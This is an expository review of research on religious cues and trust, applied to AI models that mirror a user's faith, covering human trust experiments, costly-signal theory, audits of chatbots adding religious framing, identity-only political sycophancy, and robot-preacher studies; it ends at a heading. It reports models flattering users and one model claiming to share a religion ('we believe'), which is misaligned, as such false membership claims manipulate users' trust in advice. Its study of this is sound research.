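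A religious cue that helps with one audience can fail to help with another. Chia and Jih (1994) showed high-school students in Illinois, most of them Christian, pictures of several women and asked which was most likely to have good qualities, including trustworthiness. More students picked a particular woman when she was dressed as a nun. Dressing a man as a Catholic brother had the same effect. Muslim pupils in Malaysia, if anything, rated the people in Catholic clothing slightly lower.

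Blais and colleagues (2018) tested how a partner's religious profile and track record of honesty affect trust. Christian participants played 100 rounds of a game in which a partner, actually a computer, reported the result of a coin toss and they guessed whether the report was true. The partner's profile described a Christian or a Muslim who either almost always or never volunteered for religious causes. In the first round, before they had seen the partner tell the truth or lie, participants made 45 decisions to trust a practising partner and 43 to trust a non-practising one, which was not a significant difference. Over the game, they came to trust their partners 66% of the time, which matched how often the partners told the truth.

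The result is somewhat reassuring, because people who could check the answers soon ignored the profile. But participants could learn within seconds whether a coin-tossing partner was honest, while someone who asks an assistant where to invest a pension may wait thirty years to learn whether the advice was good. The first round, when participants knew only the profile, is probably closer to that situation, but one decision per person is limited evidence.

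The clearest backlash comes from Turkey, where Hellyer, Gereke and colleagues (2026) interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,170 adults in person for *Religious markers reduce perceived trustworthiness in a Muslim-majority country*. Each respondent looked at photographs of six people and estimated, from 0 to 10, how likely each person was to return a lost wallet with everything in it. The researchers had edited the photographs so that the same man appeared clean-shaven, with a full beard, or with the full beard and trimmed moustache that the most conservative Muslims wear. The same woman appeared with her hair uncovered, in the common *türban* headscarf, or in a black chador, which covers everything but the face.

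The ordinary beard lowered the estimate by 0.68 points, the conservative beard by 1.28, and the chador by 0.94. The *türban* had no overall effect, though religious respondents trusted women who wore it more than women with uncovered hair or in a chador. Even highly religious people, however, trusted the bearded men less. By comparison, changing a person's job, for example from sales clerk to doctor, raised the estimate by 0.71.

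Hellyer and colleagues attribute this to the other things a beard conveys in Turkey. Respondents took the badges as signs of political orientation as well as piety, and found the wearers less attractive. So a person can share someone's faith and still dislike what their way of displaying it implies. If a model has only the information that a user is Muslim, it can't predict which display would suit her. If it uses a strict one, full of Arabic formulas, she may associate it with a party or movement she can't stand.

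Outside the laboratory, shared religion does seem to increase giving. *Religious People Donate More and Are More Courteous than Secular Individuals*, by Goldner, Zamir and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Jerusalem in which religious people gave more than secular people did, especially to religious fundraisers. Because people gave real money, this is stronger evidence about behaviour than a rating of a photograph. But people can give to a fundraiser out of solidarity without believing anything he tells them.

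### Coded language in politics

Unlike an assistant, a politician who wants to sound devout to devout voters is also heard by everyone else. David Kuo, who worked on faith-based programmes in George W. Bush's White House, revealed in 2006 that Bush's speeches contained phrases meant for evangelicals alone. One was "wonder-working power", which comes from a hymn but would sound like ordinary speechwriting to most listeners.

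In *God talk*, Calfano and Djupe (2009) tested coded religious phrases using fictitious candidates. The phrases increased support among white evangelical Protestants but had no effect on mainline Protestants or Catholics. Djupe and Calfano later wrote in a guest post for Religion News Service that evangelicals also judged the candidate who used the phrases to be more conservative. Evangelicals therefore inferred his politics as well as his faith from the phrases, and may have supported him because of his politics.

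*God Save This "Broken" Land* (Calfano, Djupe and Wilson, 2013) looked for a British equivalent of the effect in the 2010 election campaign, when David Cameron's Conservatives often called the country "broken". The results were mixed. Only some phrases led British evangelicals, but not everybody else, to see a candidate as religious and conservative.

In *Cueing God*, McLaughlin and Wise (2014) showed a national sample of 520 Americans the website of an invented congressional candidate, with either subtle or overt religious cues. The overt cues risked alienating a large share of voters. McLaughlin and Wise found that cues worked better the more religious the voter was, but Djupe and Calfano, describing the same study, say that bold cues reduced support even among the most religious. Both can be true if bold cues reduced support less among the most religious than among other voters.

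An assistant in a private chat doesn't need coded religious language, because no one else is listening. It could talk openly like a Baptist to a Baptist without alienating Catholics. But the Baptist might not like it. If devout voters find a candidate's piety excessive, they may well feel the same about an assistant that ends a tax calculation with a blessing.

### What a free phrase is worth

A religious phrase is evidence that a speaker is trustworthy only if trustworthy people use it more often than other people do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 strangers offer to advise a woman on her savings and 100 of them are trustworthy, so each has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Of the trustworthy advisers, 80 use a phrase from her religion because they grew up with it, while only 20 of the others use it. Of the 100 people who use the phrase, 80 are trustworthy, so hearing it should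 raise her estimate from 50% to 80%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. She starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates, 80% divided by 20%, which gives 4 to 1. The result depends on that ratio, which shrinks as more untrustworthy people learn the phrase.

| Who uses the phrase | Of 100 trustworthy speakers | Of 100 others | Chance that someone who uses it is trustworthy |
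|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people raised in the faith | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| The same people, plus swindlers who have learned it | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Everyone, because it costs nothing | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A language model that produces the phrase for any believer belongs in the bottom row. The user's religion prompts the phrase, so it appears whether the advice that follows is good or bad. If she responds as she would to somebody at her mosque, and is 80% confident in the advice, her confidence is 30 percentage points higher than the phrase justifies.

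According to the theory of costly signals, the ratio stays high when people talk to each other because religious practice is costly. Northover and colleagues mention Salafi women in London who struggled to pay for university because student loans charge interest. When one of these women says that she avoids *riba* (interest), the listener learns a good deal about her.

One problem with the theory is that a cheat can also fast or put money in the collection. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025) points out that free-riders who did so could exploit everyone else, and the system ought to collapse. Researchers have proposed several reasons why it doesn't, none of which applies to a language model. Believers expect a reward in the next life, so the sacrifice seems smaller to them than to a cheat. Some rituals require so much inside knowledge that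 a newcomer would get them wrong. Evangelicals studied in Minnesota and New York worried that their group might think them insincere when they prayed aloud. And a cheat whom the group exposes can lose his reputation and his friends.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a price sorts people. Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) first used a game to identify which Czech students were cooperators and which were free-riders, who took advantage of others. The students then chose between two groups for further rounds. One group was free, while the other required each member to throw away 15% of their money before every round to signal that they intended to contribute. The costly group was chosen by 57% of the cooperators and 32% of the free-riders. If there had been equal numbers of each, cooperators would have made up about 64% of the costly group, which is clearly above 50% but well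 below the 80% in the invented example.

In another study, however, Lang and colleagues found that signals requiring small sacrifices distinguished cooperators better than those requiring large ones, contrary to the theory. The size of the sacrifice may matter less than whether cheats and honest people see it differently. A small gesture could then be informative if only sincere people make it. The assistant's greeting still doesn't distinguish sincere speakers from insincere ones, because the model greets every Muslim in the same way.

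Listeners don't seem to fully discount signals that are easy to fake. *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* describes a trust game in which players first received a report of how their partner had divided money with someone else. In one version the report came from the partner himself, who could have been lying. In another the partner had known that the trust game was coming, and could have been generous for show. In every version, players trusted a partner with a good report substantially more than one who admitted to being mean or said nothing. The game had no religious content, but it suggests that an unverified "I'm a believer too" would make many people more trusting.

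### When shared faith is real evidence

A believer often has good reasons to prefer advisers from her own community. An adviser who has turned down a mortgage because of the interest probably understands why she would accept a lower return, and is less likely to try to talk her out of it. His religion is evidence about his values, which is useful because her question depends partly on values, but it isn't evidence that he can tell a good fund from a bad one.

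Northover and colleagues conclude that people see religious members of their own group as especially trustworthy, and they consider this the best-supported claim in the literature. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether religious people really are more trustworthy. In a trust game at a German university, more religious players returned a larger share of the money, but only 48 people took part. In studies in Mauritius and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, players could secretly cheat to keep money from going to a distant fellow believer. Of the five religious practices studied, only two were associated with less cheating: prayer on Tanna, and a Hindu ritual in Mauritius in which people drag carts by hooks through their skin.

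Shared faith may be better evidence of trustworthiness than faith alone. Orbell and colleagues (1992) had residents of Logan, Utah, play a game in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Mormons who went to church more often cooperated more, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.27. There was no such correlation among Logan's other residents, or in a comparison city in Oregon. About three-quarters of the people in Logan were Mormons, so Mormon players could assume that the other player was probably Mormon too. A Mormon in Logan might therefore be right to trust a devout fellow Mormon a little more than a devout person of another faith. But the experiment can't rule out that devout Mormons would have cooperated just as much with anybody.

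Sosis (2005) argues that religion's apparent effect on trust may be illusory. This is plausible partly because members of a close community have other reasons to rely on each other. A woman who lends money to a man from her synagogue may know his parents and expect the rabbi to hear about it if he doesn't pay. She could expect repayment even if she had a low opinion of his character.

Shared faith is good evidence when the speaker has lived it among people who would notice a pretence, and when the listener's question depends on the values that come with it. Collins met both conditions reasonably well. He had professed his Christianity in public for years before the pandemic, and some of the participants' distrust of scientists was about values. But clinical trials had to establish whether the vaccine worked, and a Hindu or an atheist could have reported the results just as accurately.

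An assistant that says "we" has not lived such a life. Its answers could still reflect a religion's values if a company trained it on the rulings of recognised scholars and paid those scholars to check its work. Their checking would give a Muslim saver a good reason to rely on its answers about *riba*, and that reason would be just as good if the assistant never used a Muslim greeting.

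## Tests of model output: what models write when they know a user's religion

Researchers have had real models write messages similar to the five fictional replies to the Muslim saver. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write short emails in which a financial adviser tells a client about the importance of buying global stocks, a house or life insurance. The prompts described the adviser and the client each as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or with no stated religion. Combining these descriptions with the three financial decisions made 48 prompts. In mid-2025, three researchers each gave every prompt to the free versions of all three chatbots, producing 432 emails.

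### Emails between believers

Khan and colleagues classed religious framing as explicit if the email quoted scripture or used words such as *halal*, *dharma* or "stewardship", and as implicit if the email only hinted at religion, for instance by mentioning growing blessings. Only 15% of ChatGPT's emails, 13% of Gemini's and 18% of Grok's had no religious framing. The framing was explicit in 83% of Gemini's emails and in a little over 70% of ChatGPT's and Grok's.

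Even these figures understate how often the chatbots used religious framing when either person had a religion, because they include 27 emails in which neither did. None of those 27 had any religious framing. Without them, the share of emails with no religious framing falls to roughly 7% for Gemini, 9% for ChatGPT and 13% for Grok. One word about religion in the prompt was usually enough to produce religious framing.

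When adviser and client had the same religion, the emails openly appealed to the shared faith in 24 of the 27 combinations of religion, decision and chatbot. The three exceptions were all emails between Hindus about stocks. Writing as a Muslim adviser to a Muslim client, ChatGPT called planning for the future "part of fulfilling our duty to family and community". The word "our" makes this a membership claim, though ChatGPT made it on the adviser's behalf.

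When the prompt gave only the adviser's religion, the email to the client used that religion in 21 of 27 combinations. This can't be mirroring, because the client had no stated religion to mirror. Khan and colleagues think the chatbots assumed that the client shared the adviser's faith. The researchers sometimes call these clients "non-religious", but the prompts didn't describe them that way.

The emails differed across the three religions. The chatbots used the vocabulary of Islamic finance more often and more fluently than Hindu terms such as *grihastha*, the householder's stage of life. They also tended to tell Christians and clients with no stated religion that they "should" do something, but more often told Muslims and Hindus that they "may wish to consider" it. The softer wording may be worse advice when the recommendation is to buy life insurance before having children.

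Religious greetings, such as "Assalamu Alaikum" or "Namaste", appeared in 90 of the 432 emails, and 58 quoted or referred to scripture. ChatGPT did the first round of this coding and the researchers reviewed it, so the counts are approximate. The chatbots seem to have used a religion's vocabulary much more often than its greetings, even when the prompt stated each person's religion.

### What a ghostwriter would do

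A human ghostwriter asked for an email from a Muslim financial adviser to a Muslim client would probably assume that religion matters to the email, because otherwise the request wouldn't mention it. The chatbots may have interpreted their prompts the same way. Khan and colleagues could have tested this by describing some advisers and clients as left-handed. If the emails had then dwelt on left-handedness, the results would be better evidence of how chatbots interpret details in a prompt than of how they treat religion.

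The chatbots were also writing in someone else's name, so "our duty" is true when a Muslim adviser signs the email. The experiment gave the chatbots no opportunity to claim that they themselves belonged to a religion.

The coding also doesn't separate useful information from religious decoration. It classes an email as explicitly biased if it tells a Muslim client that some funds are *halal*, but also if it only adds a blessing to ordinary advice. It even counts the word "stewardship", which fund managers of no religion often use. The 83% figure for Gemini therefore doesn't measure how often it used religion to win clients over.

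Khan and colleagues say they did not study whether the recommendations themselves changed with religion. But they also write, without giving a count, that the emails tended to leave out conventional investments for Muslim clients. If that is right, the omission matters more than any greeting, because a Muslim client who is content with an ordinary index fund would never hear about one.

The chatbots have changed a good deal since 2025. Emails that one researcher collected about a month after the others scored 0.15 points lower on a scale from 0 (no religious framing) to 2 (explicit), but the difference was only marginally significant. No one tested how clients would react to the emails, so we don't know whether a Hindu client, for example, would have liked or disliked the mention of *grihastha*.

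The experiment is most informative about businesses that want a chatbot with a religious voice. A company that tells its sales chatbot to write as a Muslim adviser to Muslim customers is using almost the same prompt as the experiment, and can expect the chatbot to comply. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how an assistant with no assigned persona responds to a user who has mentioned her religion in passing.

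### Advice about changing religion

Most earlier tests of how models handle religion measured hostility. In 2021, for example, Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mentioned violence in 66% of its continuations of text about Muslims, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. Researchers have also tested whether models mention religion too little, but neither kind of test would detect a model that is too friendly.

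Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, came closer by having assistants reply in their own voice to a simulated believer. The simulated user wrote, "I have been [RELIGION A] for my entire life", said they now felt drawn to another religion, and asked for the assistant's thoughts. The 14 religions, which included atheism and agnosticism, allow 182 possible changes from one to another. Twenty models responded to each, giving 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 scored every answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), with 4 as neutral.

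The researchers calculated two main scores for each model. For each religion, they averaged the scores of the answers to people joining it (*J*) and, separately, those to people leaving it (*L*).

- *Supportiveness* is the average of *J* + *L* − 8 over all the religions. Because every answer concerns one religion the user would leave and one they would join, this works out as twice the distance between the model's average answer and the neutral 4.
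- *Asymmetry* is the average gap between *J* and *L*, whichever is larger. If a model's answers average 5.5 for people becoming Catholic and 3.5 for Catholics leaving, Catholicism contributes a gap of 2.

A model that went along with every user would have high supportiveness and no asymmetry, because it would encourage a Catholic converting to Buddhism as warmly as a Buddhist converting to Catholicism. High asymmetry therefore shows that the model responds better to some religions than to others, whoever is asking, which is different from mirroring.

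All 20 models were more encouraging about joining Catholicism than about leaving it, and all 20 did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses. The models differed on other religions. For instance, Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 tended to steer people away from Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to favour it. Rewording the question, such as by saying that the user had already decided, changed the scores but not the overall pattern.

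Grok 4.20 gave the most lopsided answers. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that meditating didn't require abandoning Catholicism, and warned against "spiritual tourism". It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the shift was "profound" and that the attraction might be what Christians call grace.

Some asymmetry may reflect good advice. Jehovah's Witnesses may shun people who leave, and a friend who knew this would probably mention it to someone thinking of joining. Israelsen and colleagues avoid calling the asymmetries bias, and they take no view on whether a model should encourage or question conversions.

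The supportiveness score is the one relevant to mirroring. Anthropic's Claude models discouraged changes of religion on average, and all the other models encouraged them. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the encouragement may reflect sycophancy. The score can't distinguish that from respect for the user's choice, which is also possible, since a user who says they feel drawn to a religion hasn't asked for a debate.

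### Appeals to shared identity

To check GPT 5.4's scoring, six people rated 28 of the answers, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's. One of the researchers then searched the same 28 answers for the persuasion techniques described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Appeals to commitment and consistency appeared in 23, appeals to authority in 17 and appeals to what other people do in nine. Seven used liking, mostly by being warm and validating. None appealed to a shared identity, which Cialdini calls unity.

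The appeals to consistency show that a model can use someone's religion to persuade them without claiming to share it. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". A lifelong Hindu may find that more persuasive than any greeting. It is also a substantial theological claim that many Hindus would dispute.

Finding no appeals to shared identity in 28 answers is only weak evidence that they are rare. If one answer in a hundred contained such an appeal, a random sample of 28 would miss it about three times in four. ChatGPT alone receives roughly 16 million requests a week about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, so at that rate it would make about 160,000 of these appeals a week. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers picked four answers at each of the seven scores, so it contains far more extreme answers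 than a user would normally see.

Israelsen and colleagues report a response in which a model clearly claimed to belong to a religion. When an agnostic said they felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek v3.1 replied, "As Latter-day Saints (Mormons), we believe in continuing revelation", although nobody had asked it to play a Latter-day Saint. It added that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn and grow. Given the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the social difficulties of leaving the church and recommended talking to former members as well as devoted ones.

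DeepSeek used "we" for followers of the religion the user was considering, rather than the user's current religion. This may be more worrying than mirroring a religion the user already has, because someone who is still deciding has less experience of the faith to help them judge claims about what "we" believe. But the researchers chose this single answer to show how far two models could differ, and they did not count how many similar answers there were.

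Examples of models using religious language without claiming to share the user's faith were easier to find. Grok told the Catholic drawn to Buddhism to treat this as a time for "ruthless honesty and prayer". Llama 4 Maverick suggested that a Catholic drawn to agnosticism explore the doubts through prayer and scripture. Advising someone who is unsure whether God exists to pray favors belief, though a priest might well give the same advice.

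Israelsen and colleagues deliberately tested the models without user profiles, chat history or special instructions. This makes the comparison between religions cleaner, but it gives a model little to mirror. The user writes in plain English, without a greeting the model could return. They name two religions, so it isn't obvious which one the model should claim to share if it wants to please them. The conversation also ends after one answer, before the model can pick up how they talk. Someone who has spent a month asking the same assistant about Ramadan recipes and Qur'an lessons may get quite different replies.

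### Whether a label is enough

The best evidence on identity-only sycophancy, where a label alone shifts a model's opinions, comes from American politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated a user's identity from the user's opinions. They wrote 450 short, factual news items about policy disputes and asked 13 models for an opinion on each. The models saw the news item alone, with a description of the user's political group, with a first-person argument for one side that didn't reveal who was making it, or with both. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

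All 13 models shifted their answers towards the presumed politics of the user's group when the user stated no opinion. The size of the shift varied widely between models. Across groups, Kimi K2.5's answers spanned 15.8 points of the 20-point scale, while Mistral Small 3.2's spanned 4.

The models that shifted most in response to users' identities generally shifted less in response to their opinions (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B shifted comparatively little in response to an identity label, but its answers to people arguing for the right and for the left were 10.3 points apart. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinions that users stated, so a test that used only stated opinions would not have detected a problem with it. Similarly, a model that does not give in to a user who argues for a strict reading of Islamic law might still give stricter advice to users identified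 as Muslim.

Some models followed the label even when the user's stated views contradicted it. When someone described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved nearly seven points to the right. The three judges agreed with each other less here, so the exact figure is doubtful. If religious labels work the same way, a Muslim who says she is happy with her conventional bank could still get the advice meant for someone who isn't.

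The shift that an identity label caused was also harder to spot. With only the news item, 18% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the user gave just an identity. The share of answers that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% with an opinion and to 20% with an identity. An answer that leans towards the user while appearing to weigh both sides is more likely to pass as neutral advice.

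There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to religion. The "label" was a short profile of the group's demographics and politics, so the models had little to infer. "Methodist" is a much weaker clue to a person's views on air pollution than "Committed Conservative" is. A religious label might have a comparable effect on questions that divide believers from everybody else, such as abortion or assisted dying. But there is no Methodist position on whether a 1.8% fund fee is too high, so the label gives a model no reason to change its answer.

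The group closest to a religious one was "Faith and Flag Conservatives", whom the researchers placed furthest to the right. Six of the 13 models moved less for this group than for Committed Conservatives, by 1.2 to 4 points. In these cases the models tended to analyse the group from outside instead of adopting its point of view. The two groups differ in many ways, so the models may have been reacting to how extreme the politics were rather than being more careful around faith.

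The experiment could not have detected open mirroring, because the instructions told the models not to mention the user's name, persona or social category. This ruled out phrases such as "as a fellow conservative". The instructions also combined a description of the user's background with a request for an opinion, which was close to a request for a tailored answer.

### Memory profiles and real conversations

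Jain and colleagues tested models with memory profiles, which made some models more agreeable, and with the full conversations from which a model had extracted those profiles. They adapted the requests for advice from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so an answer that found no fault with the poster was too agreeable.

Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in 30% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 in 36%. Profiles raised these rates by 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. The full conversations raised them by only 12 and 2 points, although a profile can't contain anything about the student that wasn't in the conversation.

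Jain and colleagues suspect that the instructions were responsible: each profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, which may have mattered more than the personal details. They also found no link between how well a model understood a student's personality and how agreeable it became. If they are right about the instructions, an assistant with "user is Muslim" in its memory might be more agreeable for reasons unrelated to Islam, and it would treat an atheist with an equally long profile the same way.

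Religious register works differently, because a model has to know, or guess, which greeting to use. It is more like the political explanations in the same study, which came closer to a student's views only when the model could infer them. Jain and colleagues did not measure style or tone, which they list among the forms of mirroring that still need research.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found limited evidence that memory affects word choice. They gave ChatGPT-4o four opinions typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers to the Republican persona used "economy" and "local" more, and those to the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more. The pattern was similar whether the opinions were in ChatGPT's memory or in the custom instructions, a box where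 users can describe themselves. With eight questions and so few personas, some of this could be chance. But a model that adjusts its vocabulary to a user's politics could plausibly do the same for religion, for example by using "stewardship" with a Baptist.

They also found it surprisingly hard to get ChatGPT to remember anything. It saved nothing when they repeated the persona's opinions up to ten times. It saved an opinion about abortion only after eight messages of discussion, but then saved the bare statement "I support DEI programs" on the first attempt. So a user can't easily predict whether an assistant will remember a passing mention of her mosque.

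### A statement, a name or a greeting

The way a model learns a user's identity can matter as much as the identity itself. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used six kinds of cue to tell seven models a user's age, gender or race. For each kind of cue, they tested whether answers differed significantly between groups on eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons across the three attributes.

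Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on race and gender with 14.8 million prompts, and also asked the models to guess the user's race (*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, 2026). The table's middle column gives the number of comparisons in which Weeber and colleagues found differences between groups. The right-hand column shows how often GPT-5.2 recognised that a user was Black in Tonneau and Sehgal's experiment.

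| Identity cue | Comparisons with group differences | Black users whom GPT-5.2 recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 20 of 24 (in the user's message) | 99% |
| Name | 1 of 24 (in the system prompt) | 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names |
| Earlier conversations | 9 of 24 | under 2% |
| Dialect | not tested | 10% |

Khan and colleagues used the strongest kind of cue, a plain statement of religion in the request. Models may behave quite differently when the only cue is a name such as Maryam. Weeber and colleagues warn that very explicit cues may exaggerate how much models personalise, because people rarely announce their gender or race before asking a question. Religion is a partial exception, since someone asking about Ramadan, confession or keeping kosher often has to state their religion to get a useful answer.

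Testing only one kind of cue can also mislead. Tonneau and colleagues found that the changes in models' answers were nearly identical for two racial groups signalled by the same cue (a correlation of about 0.98), but much less alike for two cues signalling the same group (0.66). They calculate that in 32% of cases, an audit using one cue would disagree with most of the other cues about which race a model favoured. A test of religious mirroring that used only "I am Muslim" could easily miss how models respond to "as-salamu alaykum", or vice versa.

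Weeber and colleagues also found that differences between groups varied with the kind of question. They found the most in judgments of personal disputes and in medical advice, and very few when the models wrote about political issues. If religion follows the same pattern, mirroring would be easier to find in answers about a family dispute than in political essays.

Dialect is probably the closest parallel to a religious greeting, since both are part of how a person talks. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models, and one of them, OLMo 2, never guessed when asked that users who wrote in African American English were Black. But dialect still changed OLMo 2's answers, and the resulting differences between Black and white users were larger than for either of the other models.

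A model could return "as-salamu alaykum" in the same way, because one greeting tends to follow the other in its training text. None of these studies counted how often an assistant, speaking for itself, goes on from the greeting to say "we Muslims". Most of the experiments on identity cues could not have detected this, because they asked the models to answer with yes, no or a number.

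## Experiments with users: does a machine that sounds like them win their trust?

A model can easily produce a religion's vocabulary, but this makes bad advice more persuasive only if users respond to it. People respond to a fellow believer partly because they assume the person speaks from a life in the faith, and users know that ChatGPT has not lived one. Most experiments on how people react to a machine that resembles them have tested dialect and opinions rather than faith.

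### An assistant that uses the user's dialect

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing a religious register. The experiment covered two sociolects, African American English and queer slang. A sociolect is a way of speaking that marks someone as part of a social group. The participants were 498 Black and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who were familiar with their group's sociolect.

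Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details, then answered hard questions, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An AI agent offered help in standard English for one video and in the participant's sociolect for the other. Instead of its answer, the agent showed only a friendly, moderately confident phrase, such as "I'd be happy to help" followed by "I would say it's", and the participant chose whether to use the agent's response or answer alone. Participants believed they would earn points for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They could judge the agent only by its language, so the share of offers they accepted measured how much they relied on it, separately from how much they said they trusted it.

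Basoah and colleagues expected the sociolect to increase reliance and trust, but it slightly reduced both among Black participants, by 0.12 and 0.19 standard deviations respectively. Queer participants said they trusted the two agents about equally. The paper's abstract reports that they relied less on the one that used slang, but the difference (0.08 standard deviations) was not statistically significant. The slang gave them a stronger sense of dealing with a social being, but this did not lead them to accept more of the agent's answers.

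Participants' stated impressions of an agent poorly predicted how much they relied on it. Of all the impressions the researchers measured, satisfaction correlated most strongly with reliance, but it explained only 8% to 19% of the variation. Some believers who say in a survey that they would never trust a chatbot that quotes scripture may still follow its advice.

Basoah and colleagues suggest that Black participants saw the agent as claiming an identity it couldn't have. One wrote that they disliked the idea of AI using African American English, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. But the researchers tagged only 1.4% of Black participants' comments as calling the agent disrespectful, while 15.6% praised the standard English agent as easy to understand. Another participant said the agent using the dialect seemed not to know "how to speak proper English". Much of the effect may therefore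 come from the dialect's low status. Believers attach no such stigma to religious language, and an assistant that quotes the Psalms might even sound educated.

The experiment also provides little evidence about mirroring that users don't notice, because its statistics include only the 399 Black and 406 queer participants who recognised that the agent was using their sociolect. A Baptist who reads "stewardship" in an answer about pensions may not recognise it as religious language. The questions were in standard English, too, so nothing in the conversation prompted the agent to use the sociolect. This is closer to adding a blessing to an answer about tax than to returning a user's religious greeting.

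### Friendliness and agreement

A blessing is friendly as well as religious, so it might increase trust just by being warm. Agreement might do the same. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested compliments and agreement separately and together. In their study, 224 Americans each discussed driverless cars with one of four versions of an agent built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The agent began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either argued for that opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the participant or used a neutral, professional tone.

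Participants rated how authentic the agent seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Agent's manner | Agreed with the participant | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the agent agreed with participants, it seemed less authentic if it was complimentary and more authentic if it was neutral. In Sun and Wang's mediation analysis, these differences in authenticity led to corresponding differences in trust. Twenty-six participants expressed scepticism about the agent that both praised and agreed with them, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant whose agent agreed in a neutral tone thought it had done so because "I was making good points".

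The complimentary agent also gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56), which was associated with greater trust. So a warm manner can help an assistant that doesn't simply agree with users, and a religious greeting followed by sound, independent advice may work the same way.

The evidence on trust is weaker than these results might suggest. Sun and Wang measured trust by questionnaire and did not test whether anyone acted on the agent's advice. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary agent 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Opinions about driverless cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who began with a definite opinion, 73% of those who used the neutral agent that agreed with them kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral agent that presented both sides.

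If the pattern holds for religion, an effusive assistant that blesses a Muslim saver and endorses everything she says might make her suspicious. An assistant that guesses she holds strict views on banking and expresses them in a restrained tone might seem more sincere. That would be identity-only sycophancy without religious language, and she would have little reason to discount it. A test of religious register therefore needs to compare a religious greeting with an equally warm secular one. Otherwise it can't show whether the religious content or the warmth made the difference.

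### Robot preachers

The best experiments suggest that people trust a religious machine less than a human preacher. In 2019, a robot called Mindar, built to look like the deity of mercy, began giving sermons at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher in a neighbouring building. They rated the human's credibility at 3.51 out of 5 and the robot's at 3.12. Visitors received 1,000 yen for taking part and could give any of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the human, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who had heard the robot.

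The two audiences already differed in belief, with only 39% of Mindar's believing in God compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The sermons also differed. The gap in donations persisted when the researchers adjusted for beliefs and earlier gifts, but this can miss other differences. The robot was associated with fewer donations mainly among visitors who thought highly of human preachers, and there was almost no difference among those who rated human preachers as less credible.

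A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, dealt with both problems. Jackson and colleagues randomly chose which days a robot or a human would preach, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. Of the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot rated the preacher 1.15 points less credible on the five-point scale, donated less of the S$5 they had earned, and rated the temple itself 0.80 points lower. A bank that gives its chatbot a pious voice might similarly damage its own reputation as well as the chatbot's.

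In the third study, which involved no robot, 274 people recruited online as Christians received a sermon that Jackson had written. Half read that a preacher had written it, and the other half that an AI program had. The AI label reduced the author's credibility from 7.55 to 4.40 on a ten-point scale. It had a much smaller effect on the religious commitment people expected to feel if they heard the sermon at their own place of worship, which fell from 6.41 to 5.41.

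Jackson and colleagues explain these results with the theory of costly signals, since a robot cannot sacrifice anything for its faith, as a celibate priest does. Jackson told Medical Xpress, in *Robot preachers, AI programs may undermine credibility of religious groups, study finds* (2023), that "religious leaders need credibility, and robots aren't credible". But the credibility questions partly guaranteed this result. One was whether the author believed the sermon's message, and a reader who knows that software has no beliefs would have to give the AI a low score. The donations in Singapore are better evidence, because giving cost the visitors money.

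A bigger obstacle to applying these studies to assistants is that they compared a religious machine with a religious human, while the question about mirroring is whether a religious machine wins more trust than one that doesn't present itself as religious. A chatbot that says "we Muslims" could be much less credible than an imam and still be more persuasive than the same chatbot without the phrase. Sincerity also matters unusually much in preaching. Someone might want a preacher to live by the sermon but care only that a financial adviser gets the fees right.

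### The same words with a different author

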